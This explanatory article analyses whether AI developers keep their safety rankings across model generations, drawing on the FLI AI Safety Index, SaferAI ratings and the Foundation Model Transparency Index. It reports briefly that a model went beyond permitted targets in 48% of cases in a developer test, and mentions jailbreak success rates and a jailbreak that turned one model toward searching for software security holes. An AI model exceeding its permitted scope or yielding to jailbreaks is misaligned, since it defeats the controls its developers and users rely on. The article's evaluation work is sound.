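# Do AI developers keep their safety rank from one model generation to the next?

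## What a lasting safety ranking would show, and how to measure one

An AI developer is a company that trains and releases AI models. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Over the past few years, several outside organisations have begun to rank these companies, or their models, on safety. Some compare what the companies do and publish, such as their risk assessments and their rules for holding back a dangerous release. Others test the models, for example by asking for help with a chemical weapon and counting how often the model gives it, or by setting a difficult task and watching for cheating. A few of these organisations have ranked the same companies more than once, with new models released in between, so we can check whether the companies kept their places.

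The answer matters most in the first weeks after a release. A hospital that wants software to summarise patient records, or a regulator with enough staff to inspect one release in five, often faces a model with no independent test record. Both know who made it. They may also know that its maker came first, or last, in a ranking a year ago, but that earlier place is useful only if it predicts the next one. Nor do most buyers choose a model once and stop there. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, points out that an organisation which standardises on one provider ends up running whatever that provider ships, across price tiers and across generations. (A new generation, here, is any release that replaces an earlier model, whether the number goes from GPT-5 to GPT-6 or only from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.)

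If developers keep their safety rank from one generation to the next, a developer's reputation is evidence about models that nobody outside the company has examined, and a buyer can reasonably rely on it while waiting for test results. Ranks could persist because successive models from one company share staff, training data, methods for teaching a model to refuse, and filters on inputs and outputs, so the weaknesses of one model may well recur in the next.

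Bosnjakovic's results fit this picture, although they compare developers across traits rather than over time. Bosnjakovic gave 18 models from six developers short passages with a blank to fill, and scored each choice on a five-point scale. For 14 of the traits, one end of the scale was a clear fault, such as overconfidence or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Among the five developers with complete results, Anthropic had the least or second-least of the fault on 13 of these traits, and Meta had the most on 10. The 14 traits are not all independent, since five are forms of sycophancy and two are the same trait with the scale reversed. Models from the same developer also differed from one another about as much as the developers did.

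If each round of releases reshuffles the order, a company's name is a poor guide to safety, and every model needs its own test before anyone relies on it. This is also plausible, because a developer may change its training methods, lose some caution while pushing hard for coding skill, or repair a fault that testers had exposed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model misbehaved less often in five families and more often in four, though the paper presents only two of the rises, in OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok, as firm findings.

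Safety can change greatly between one company's models. For the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond the targets it had permission to touch. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. These are the developer's own figures, and OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards used in normal deployment. Even so, a buyer who judged GPT-6 Astra by its predecessor would have badly misjudged it on this point.

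None of this shows whether ranks last, because scores can change while ranks stay the same. If every developer halves its failure rate, for example, the order doesn't change. The top and bottom of a ranking might also stay the same while the middle changes. A buyer could then use past ranks to avoid the worst developers but not to choose among the rest.

### Practice ratings and behavioural tests

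A practice rating scores what a company does and discloses, and experts usually assign it after reading documents. One example is the Future of Life Institute's half-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose grades rest largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that these grades do not certify how safely any individual model performs.

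A behavioural test scores what a model does when a tester gives it set tasks or attacks. The security company Gray Swan runs new releases through its own benchmarks and publishes each model's results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One benchmark uses jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. When the attacker wanted help with chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released a day apart.

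Practice ratings are likely to be steadier than test scores. A whistleblowing policy or a safety committee stays in place when the company replaces a model, so a reviewer who returns after six months will find many of the same documents. The reviewer also knows which company is being graded and may remember its last grade. In Gray Swan's public attack competitions, by contrast, participants don't know which model they are attacking. Each new model is also scored on its own answers, and the attackers may have learned new techniques since the last round.

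This expectation could be wrong about either kind of evidence. A company that publishes its first full safety framework can rise in a practice rating from one edition to the next. A developer that uses the same well-made filter with every model may keep its rank on a jailbreak test for years. The two kinds of evidence also overlap somewhat, since the Future of Life Institute includes benchmark results in the material it gives its reviewers.

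The hospital wants to know how the next model will act, so a stable order on behavioural tests is more direct evidence for it than a stable order on practice ratings. The order on practice ratings helps the hospital only if good practice leads to good behaviour, which is a separate question. A regulator may care whether a company reports incidents or lets outsiders test its models before release, however well the current model behaves.

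### How quickly the models change

A flagship is the most capable model a developer offers to the public on a given date. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic replaced theirs about every two months.

| OpenAI | Date in 2026 | Anthropic | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (for coding) | 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May |
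| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November |

Most of these dates come from the companies' release logs, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). The date for Fable 5.2 is the date of Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The dates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 come from press reports, Goldman's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (2026) and Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

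The table leaves out the smaller and cheaper models, which many customers use. Anthropic released five of these between late June and early October, counting Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which sat below the Fable line. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra between its last two flagships. Old models also disappear quickly. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October, less than six months after its launch, though programmers could still use it through OpenAI's API, the interface for building it into other software (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

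A half-yearly index compares companies at two dates, so it can miss models that are released and replaced in between. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its summer 2026 edition on 3 June, when the flagships were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which was six days old. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, before the grades came out in July. If another edition stopped collecting evidence six months later, on 3 December, the flagships would be GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would each have been a flagship between the two dates but not on either one. Reviewers might still read documents about those four models, but no grade would be specific to any of them.

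A model can change while its name stays the same. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after launch. The US government had restricted the model, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that got it to search for security holes in software. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new system for detecting and blocking such attempts. A tester who measured resistance to jailbreaks on 10 June and again on 2 July could have correctly recorded two different scores for "Fable 5".

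### Two measures of how far an order holds

The simpler measure is the share of developer pairs that keep their order from one round to the next. It is the number of pairs in which the developer ahead in the first round is still ahead in the second, divided by the total number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n developers that appear in both rounds. A result of 100% means the order stayed the same, 0% means it fully reversed, and 50% is what chance would give.

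The other measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written rho. For each developer, take the difference d between its places in the two rounds and square it. Add up the squares and put the sum into this formula:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 when the two orders are the same, 0 when they have no relation, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. This form of the formula assumes that no two developers tie.

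Suppose five developers, A to E, finish the first round in alphabetical order, and B and C swap places in the second.

| Developer | First round | Second round | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Five developers make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. Only B and C changed order, so nine of the ten pairs, or 90%, kept theirs. For rho, the squared rank differences add up to 2 and n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so rho is 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.9.

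The match between 90% and 0.9 is a coincidence. If A and E had swapped instead, only three pairs would have kept their order (30%), and rho would be −0.6. The two measures can also give different impressions of the same change because rho squares each change in rank, so one long fall counts for more than several short ones. If A drops from first to last while the other four each move up a place, six of the ten pairs keep their order, slightly better than chance, but rho is exactly 0. A reader who saw only rho might conclude that the two rankings were unrelated, even though four of the five companies stayed in the same order relative to each other.

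Either measure calls for caution when the list is short, because developers can keep their rank by chance. Five developers can finish in 120 different orders, and five of those orders match the first round or differ from it by one swap of neighbours. A random second ranking would therefore give a rho of 0.9 or better about 4% of the time. With three developers, a random ranking would match the old order one time in six.

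Bosnjakovic reports a Kendall's W of 0.527 for the agreement among the study's 14 orders. Kendall's W measures agreement among many rankings at once, from 0 to 1, and this value is equivalent to an average rho of about 0.49 between the orders on two traits. So the pattern is real but loose, with many exceptions for any single pair of traits.

### What can mislead

Four things can make a ranking look more stable, or less stable, than it is.

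Companies join and leave the lists between rounds. A newcomer that enters at the top pushes every other developer down a place even if nothing about them has changed, so a fair comparison re-ranks only the developers that appear in both rounds.

Raters change their indicators, and a new set can raise a company's rank when its conduct hasn't changed, or hide a real decline in its conduct.

Some gaps in score are smaller than the measurement error, so repeating the test could reverse the order by chance. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found a 34-point gap between the best and worst models, but with only ten evaluations per model, no model differed significantly from the others after correction for multiple comparisons.

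Developers can keep the same ranks while all their safety scores fall, and both measures will then show perfect stability. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a similar case for one developer. Attacks succeeded 10% more often against the newer Claude models than against the older ones, but Claude was still the safest family in the test.

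## The AI Safety Index, 2024 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published its AI Safety Index four times since December 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places every time. The order below them has changed a lot. The largest moves came in the latest edition, when xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Meta climbed from sixth to fourth.

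### How the institute arrives at a grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Each indicator is one question about a company, such as whether it pays outsiders who report flaws in its models.

| Domain | Indicators | What the reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders check them |
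| Current Harms | 9 | Models' scores on safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published rules for finding, measuring, reducing and governing severe risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers |
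| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure about models, voluntary codes, incident reports, lobbying |

Thirty-five of the 37 indicators come from the Winter 2025 edition. The two new ones, on serious safety incidents and on military use, both belong to Current Harms.

The institute's staff gather public material on every indicator, including technical reports, company policies, benchmark results and press investigations. They also send each company a survey. The 2026 survey had 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing, and five of the nine companies answered it. Staff then sort the evidence into one grading sheet per domain. They cannot verify what companies tell them and have to assume that official reports are true.

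Seven named experts graded the companies in 2026, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Each gave every company a letter from A+ to F in the domains they know well. The institute doesn't set weights within a domain, so a reviewer who cares most about whistleblowers can base the governance grade on that issue. It describes what each letter means and asks reviewers to grade against those descriptions instead of ranking the companies against one another. In the first edition, a C in Risk Assessment meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and an F meant that the company had not seriously engaged.

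The institute converts each reviewer's letter grades to numbers, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains with equal weight. In Winter 2025, Anthropic's domain scores were 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74. Its overall score was 2.67, which earned a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7.

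The scores are a better guide than the letter grades, because a tiny change in score can change the grade. Between the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade from C+ to C.

### The four editions compared

The table shows each company's rank, with its score in brackets. The first column's figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), and the others from the corresponding editions.

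| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (2.13) | 1 (2.64) | 1 (2.67) | 1 (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 3 (1.32) | 2 (2.10) | 2 (2.31) | 2 (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (1.55) | 3 (1.76) | 3 (2.08) | 3 (2.01) |
| Meta | 6 (0.65) | 5 (1.06) | 6 (1.10) | 4 (1.32) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 4 (1.11) | 6 (0.62) | 5 (1.12) | 5 (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 8 (0.98) | 6 (0.87) |
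| xAI | 5 (0.75) | 4 (1.23) | 4 (1.17) | 7 (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | 7 (0.37) | 7 (1.02) | 8 (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 9 (0.33) |

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and the French developer Mistral joined the index after its first edition. Each entered in last place, so its arrival did not lower any established company's rank in that edition.

The next table shows how consistent the companies' order was between consecutive editions, counting only companies that appear in both. The last three columns split the pairs of companies by whether each company is in the top three.

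| Step | All pairs that kept their order | Rho | Both in top three | One in, one below | Both below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to Summer 2025 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 0.77 | 2 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 1 of 3 |
| Summer to Winter 2025 | 20 of 21 (95%) | 0.96 | 3 of 3 | 12 of 12 | 5 of 6 |
| Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 0.79 | 3 of 3 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 10 |

The overall order looks fairly stable, mostly because the top three companies stayed ahead of the companies below them in all 36 comparisons over the three steps. Among the companies below, 11 of 19 pairs kept their order, not much more than the half expected by chance. In the latest step, exactly half did, and rho for those five companies alone was 0.1.

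Someone who knew in December 2025 only which three companies were in the upper group, and guessed the order within each group at random, would on average have ordered 21.5 of the 28 pairs correctly for Summer 2026, or 77%. The full Winter 2025 ranking ordered 82% correctly, so nearly all of its predictive value came from the division into two groups. The same three companies are very unlikely to have stayed in the upper group by luck, since a random draw of three from eight has only a 1 in 56 chance of picking them.

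The gap between the groups was narrower in 2024, when third-placed OpenAI led fourth-placed Zhipu by 0.21 points. The gap between third and fourth place grew to 0.53 in Summer 2025 and 0.91 in Winter 2025. Cumming (2025) announced the Winter edition in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* and reported that the top performers had widened their lead. The gap then shrank to 0.69. The first edition gave much weaker grounds for expecting two lasting groups than later editions did.

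The only change within the top three came in Summer 2025, when OpenAI passed Google DeepMind, as the Future of Life Institute announced in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). The institute credited OpenAI with being the only company to publish its whistleblowing policy, with a more robust approach to risk in its safety framework, and with testing models before adding safeguards. OpenAI had also answered the institute's survey in detail, after declining to take part for the first edition. In that edition, the institute lowered a company's transparency grade by one step if it declined. That penalty can't explain why OpenAI ranked below Google DeepMind at the time. Even if a step meant a whole letter, it would have lowered OpenAI's overall score by 0.17 points, and Google DeepMind was 0.23 points ahead.

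### Why the lower order moves so easily

In Winter 2025 the five companies below the top three were almost tied. Only 0.19 points separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba Cloud in eighth, and Z.ai led Meta by 0.02. If one of the four reviewers had given Meta a C instead of a D in a single domain, Meta's overall score would have risen by 0.04 and it would have overtaken Z.ai. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the reviewers disagreed or the margin of error on the scores. But the gaps were so small that readers had little reason to trust the order from fourth to eighth, even when it was published.

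The companies' scores also changed by much more than those gaps. From Winter 2025 to Summer 2026, the five scores changed by an average of 0.33 points, compared with 0.04 for the top three. DeepSeek lost 0.55 points and xAI lost 0.52, but DeepSeek dropped only one place while xAI dropped three, because DeepSeek was already near the bottom. Ranks are therefore a poor measure of how much any one company in this group has changed.

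Some of the movement may come from how the Future of Life Institute presents the evidence. The only two Chinese companies in both 2025 editions made the largest gains of any company. DeepSeek rose from 0.37 to 1.02, and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, rose from 0.62 to 1.12. For the winter edition, the institute added an explanation of Chinese AI regulation to each grading sheet, because reviewers had been judging Chinese companies by American and British habits of voluntary disclosure. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, also joined the panel. Z.ai did take some steps of its own, such as letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. But since both companies' scores jumped just as the grading of Chinese companies changed, the new grading is a likelier explanation than a sudden improvement in both companies' conduct.

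DeepSeek's score fell back to 0.47 in 2026, even though the grading sheets still included the explanation of Chinese law and Yi Zeng was still on the panel. The change in method therefore can't fully explain DeepSeek's scores. The company still had not published a safety framework or a whistleblower policy, and reviewers found little to grade in its risk assessment.

The lower group's scores are more spread out now than they were in Winter 2025, with 0.85 points between Meta in fourth place and DeepSeek in eighth. If small gaps caused much of the last reshuffle, this order should change less in the next edition, except between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 points apart.

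### xAI's fall and Meta's rise

The domain grades show where the two big moves came from.

| Domain | xAI, Winter 2025 | xAI, Summer 2026 | Meta, Winter 2025 | Meta, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D- | D | D+ |
| Current Harms | F | F | D+ | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | D | D+ | C- |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability | D | F | D | D+ |
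| Information Sharing | C | D | D- | D+ |
| Overall score | 1.17 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.32 |

xAI lost ground in four domains, and the other two were already at F. Its largest losses were in Information Sharing, down a full letter, and in Governance & Accountability. These are also the two domains that depend most on the survey, which xAI had answered for every earlier edition and did not answer in 2026.

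Taking part in the survey is itself one of the ten Information Sharing indicators, but losing the evidence about whistleblowing probably hurt xAI more. Although xAI had no public whistleblowing policy in Winter 2025, its survey response described who oversees reports inside the company, how investigations stay independent and how staff are protected from retaliation. Without a new response, reviewers had much less evidence to assess. The Future of Life Institute says the lower group's governance grades in 2026 depended largely on absence of evidence.

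The missing survey could account for most of xAI's drop in rank. The institute publishes only letter grades for the 2026 domains, but each letter covers a known range of scores. A D, for example, lies between 1.0 and 1.3. If xAI had kept its winter scores in both of these domains, its overall score would have been between about 0.88 and 1.05, which would have put it in fifth place or close to it. This is an upper limit on the survey's effect, because reviewers had other complaints in the same domains, such as a gap between what Elon Musk says about AI risk and what the company does.

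The criticism in the remaining domains concerned conduct. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, which had no data on whether its models could carry out AI research. The company's safety framework named nobody with the authority to act when a model crossed a danger threshold. Under Current Harms, reviewers cited reports that people had widely used Grok to make sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. The institute added in its recommendations that there was no sign of a meaningful safety team.

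Meta did not answer the survey in Winter 2025 but did in 2026. The institute lists it among the companies that shared details of their whistleblower policies through the survey or related documents. Its Information Sharing grade rose from D- to D+. Its Governance grade also rose, from D to D+, but that may mean very little, since its winter score was 1.28 and a D+ starts at 1.3.

Reviewers also saw substantive changes at Meta. The company had tested its models more, internally and with outsiders, and its published framework explained in more detail how a model might contribute to a disaster. Its rewards for reporting flaws now covered catastrophic risks. Reviewers also noticed a different attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a change of leadership. But Meta's grade in Current Harms fell, and one reviewer pointed to its record on child safety, including a $375 million jury verdict.

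Meta would have reached fourth place in Summer 2026 even with its winter score of 1.10, because the other four companies in the lower group all lost points and scored below that. Meta's score did rise, as the institute's statement that "Meta improved from 6th to 4th" implies, but it gained the two places because its rivals declined.

### Model tests and documents

Five of the six domains rest mainly on what companies publish, promise or report about themselves. In the sixth, Current Harms, reviewers see how each company's flagship model scored on four sets of safety benchmarks. If ratings of company practices are more stable than tests of model behaviour, company rankings should change more in this domain than in the others.

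The next table shows how many pairs of companies had different letter grades from each other in both editions, and how many of those pairs kept their order.

| Domain | 2024 to Summer 2025 | Summer to Winter 2025 | Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | 8 of 8 | 14 of 14 | 22 of 22 | 44 of 44 (100%) |
| Existential Safety | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 | 15 of 15 | 32 of 32 (100%) |
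| Risk Assessment | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 17 | 41 of 44 (93%) |
| Governance & Accountability | 9 of 13 | 11 of 14 | 21 of 22 | 41 of 49 (84%) |
| Current Harms | 9 of 13 | 14 of 19 | 21 of 23 | 44 of 55 (80%) |
| Information Sharing | 6 of 12 | 16 of 17 | 17 of 22 | 39 of 51 (76%) |

The five document-based domains kept the same order in 197 of 220 pairs, or 90%, against 80% for Current Harms. This fits the expectation only loosely. The perfect record in Existential Safety reflects how many companies fail there. Every company outside the top three has received an F in every edition, so most comparisons between them are ties and don't count. Information Sharing, the least stable domain, contains no model tests.

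Information Sharing was unstable mainly because of the first edition. In 2024 xAI and Zhipu, the only companies to answer the survey's questions directly, had the two best grades for transparency, ahead of Anthropic. Reviewers also praised xAI for supporting SB 1047, a proposed Californian law on AI safety. That edition also used different measures, including each company's score in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. The order changed when the institute rebuilt the domain for the next edition.

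The Current Harms order may be steadier than its 80% suggests. OpenAI's grade in that category rose from D+ in 2024 to B in Summer 2025, the best of any company, then fell to C- and ended at C. The Summer 2025 edition included two one-off tests of resistance to attack, one connected with the UK government's AI safety institute and one by Cisco. Later editions left out both tests because they couldn't be repeated on newer models. OpenAI's brief lead may therefore have come as much from the choice of tests as from its models.

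Comparing the 2024 edition directly with Summer 2026 gives a different result. Among the six companies graded both times, there were 12 pairs in which the two companies had different Current Harms grades from each other in both editions, and all 12 pairs kept their order. Anthropic was still first, and Zhipu was still ahead of Meta and xAI. All six companies had replaced their flagship models, most of them several times. In 2024 the institute looked at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and Grok 2. In Winter 2025 it looked at Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and newer models have since replaced those.

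This is the best sign in the index that something about a developer carries over to its next models, but it has two weaknesses. The experts who assign the letter grades know which company they are judging, and benchmarks supply only part of the evidence. In 2026, four of the nine indicators were benchmark suites, and the rest covered matters such as privacy, watermarks and military contracts. Reviewers also marked down companies with good benchmark results because of lawsuits over suicides and other real-world harm. One reviewer in the winter edition advised taking the benchmark results "with a grain of salt", since they are narrow and companies sometimes game them.

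### Do earlier grades carry over?

The companies' order may be stable partly because the reviewers know which companies they are grading and could be influenced by their earlier grades. Russell, Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur have sat on all four panels, and six of the seven reviewers in Summer 2026 had served in Winter 2025. Reviewers might give a company with a good reputation the benefit of the doubt when evidence is thin, and they may need a strong reason to change a grade they gave last time.

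All six reviewers from Summer 2025 returned for the winter edition, and the companies' order changed least between those two editions. At the other two steps, some reviewers left and the order changed more. But the winter edition also followed the shortest interval, with about four and a half months between the closing dates for evidence, compared with about seven for the other two, so companies had less time to change. Three steps are too few to separate the effect of reviewer turnover from that of time.

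Changes in the indicators match changes in the order less closely. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) used 34 indicators that summer, down from 42 in the first edition, and the order was least stable at that step. The institute has since kept the indicators nearly the same so that readers can compare editions, carrying over 32 of the 34 and then all 35. Yet the lower group reshuffled most in 2026, when the indicators had changed least.

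Several grades are hard to explain by reputation alone. In 2024 xAI got the highest transparency score of any company and zero for risk assessment, from largely the same reviewers. In 2026 the panel replaced Anthropic as the leader in Risk Assessment with OpenAI, which had tested for a wider range of risks. It also sharply criticised Anthropic's military work. Reviewers cut xAI's score by almost half in seven months. The written standards for each letter grade should also reduce the effect of reputation, because a reviewer has to match the evidence to a description.

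A milder effect is still possible among the top three, where there is plenty of evidence and it is open to interpretation. Hiding the names would be difficult, since anyone who works in the field would recognise Anthropic's safety framework from its first page. It would be better to have new reviewers grade the same sheets separately, then compare their grades with those of the returning members. The institute could make this comparison with the confidential grades it already holds.

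Companies also decide what to disclose, which no change of panel would fix, and the institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. A developer that writes long, careful reports for one model will tend to write them for the next, so it may keep its high rank because of its disclosure, whatever happens inside the company.

### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

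SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, publishes its own ratings of companies' safety frameworks. These were already available when the first AI Safety Index came out in 2024, and SaferAI updated them in October 2025 and July 2026. They largely cover the same ground as the index's Safety Frameworks domain, where the companies' order has not changed, so they might seem useful for confirming that result.

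The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings have become less independent of each other. In 2024 the institute based its Safety Frameworks section mostly on work by other research groups and named SaferAI's ratings as a related project. It has since adopted SaferAI's indicators, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs that process. The winter edition credits SaferAI with the analysis in this section, and for Summer 2026 SaferAI also supplied the underlying evidence. The institute's reviewers still assign all the grades.

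If both organisations rank Anthropic first, they may be asking the same questions about the same evidence. Their agreement can show that a second set of graders reaches a similar judgement, which is some protection against one panel's prejudices, but it can't show that the questions are right or the evidence is complete. A disagreement would be more informative, because it would have to come from the graders' judgement or the weight they gave each question.

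### The same order with weaker promises

All six companies in the first index signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They pledged to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to say under what conditions they would stop developing a model whose risks they couldn't manage. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks by that December, and reviewers found all three frameworks too vague about when a pause would begin.

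By Summer 2026 four companies had gone back on what they had promised. Axios reported the change as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put anything durable in its place. The reviewers' comments describe how each company did it:

- Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.0 it replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.
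- OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework so that it can adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
- Google DeepMind in effect dropped the commitments to pause that earlier versions of its framework had contained.
- Meta also retreated from its commitments on pausing, though the reviewers give less detail.

These four companies hold the top four places in the index. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the retreat. In a harsher public comment, Russell said that companies had abandoned the principle of releasing new systems only with matching safety measures, and now planned to release them even when that was demonstrably unsafe.

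The grades barely reflect any of this. Anthropic's overall score fell by 0.01, OpenAI's by 0.03 and Google DeepMind's by 0.07, while Meta's rose. In the Safety Frameworks domain, where a broken promise to pause ought to count most, Anthropic rose from C+ to B- and Meta from D+ to C-, OpenAI stayed at C+, and Google DeepMind fell from C+ to C.

A reviewer can defend these grades. The domain covers many things besides pausing, and Anthropic's framework was still the most detailed, with clear definitions, several levels of risk, and a commitment to outside audits. Anthropic's score may also have risen very little, since its 2.65 in the winter was already close to the 2.7 that earns a B-. But the design of the index also plays a part, because the first edition had a separate indicator for conditional pauses and the later ones don't list one. A promise to stop is now one provision among many,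 in one domain of six, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give it.

Even if the reviewers had lowered any one company's Safety Frameworks grade by a full letter, the order would have stayed the same. That company's overall score would have dropped by 0.17, which is less than any of the gaps between the four companies. Anthropic was 0.38 ahead of OpenAI, OpenAI was 0.27 ahead of Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind was 0.69 ahead of Meta. Lowering all four companies' grades by a letter would have left these gaps unchanged.

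The same three companies ranked in the same order as in the winter, but in that time the companies had made their pledges to stop depend on one another. A regulator who checked only the ranking could have missed this change. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in June 2026 that they supported having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause too. But no company has offered to stop first, and according to the Future of Life Institute, each of these statements applies only if well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

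## The Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

Information Sharing was the least stable domain of the AI Safety Index. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers the same subject in far more detail, scoring AI companies on what they tell the public about their flagship model and how they made it. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT published editions of the index in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

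Six companies appear in all three editions, and their order has changed. Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent of the six in 2023 and the two least transparent in 2025. In the AI Safety Index, by contrast, the top three companies have always ranked ahead of the rest.

### What earns a point

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company's score is the number it satisfies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the current indicators into three domains. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, including training data, computing power, energy and cost. Thirty cover the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks and the safeguards against them. The remaining 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, which uses the company forbids and how it reports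 misuse.

For the 2025 edition, two members of the team independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores and settled the others by discussion. The team then sent each company its draft scores and let it object or explain its disclosures. This raised scores by almost ten points on average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells language models to businesses, gained 19 of its final 66 points at this stage.

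Disclosure is only one part of safety practice, and a high score does not show that a model behaves safely. IBM, which scored 95 in 2025, published its model's results on a test of risks such as deception, violence and leaks of personal information. A company earns that point by testing for risks before release and publishing the results, so IBM would have earned it even if its model had done badly. A company that trained its model on rented computers and can't find out how much energy they used can still earn a point by saying so and naming the supplier. Companies also get as much credit for publishing water use as for publishing a risk assessment.

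Even so, outsiders can't check a safety test that a company doesn't publish. If companies kept their ranks in this index from year to year, a regulator could at least judge which ones were likely to make their next model easy to examine.

### Six companies in three editions

The table gives each company's rank among the six, its score in brackets, and the model the score is based on. The model names come from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) and from the company reports collected in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2024) and its 2025 counterpart.

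| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1 (54), Llama 2 | 2 (60), Llama 2 | 6 (31), Llama 4 |
| OpenAI | 2 (48), GPT-4 | 4 (49), GPT-4 | 5 (35), o3 |
| Google | 3 (40), PaLM 2 | 5 (47), Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 3 (41), Gemini 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 4 (36), Claude 2 | 3 (51), Claude 3 | 2 (46), Claude 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 5 (25), Jurassic-2 | 1 (75), Jurassic-2 | 1 (66), Jamba 1.6 |
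| Amazon | 6 (12), Titan Text | 6 (41), Titan Text Express | 4 (39), Nova Premier |

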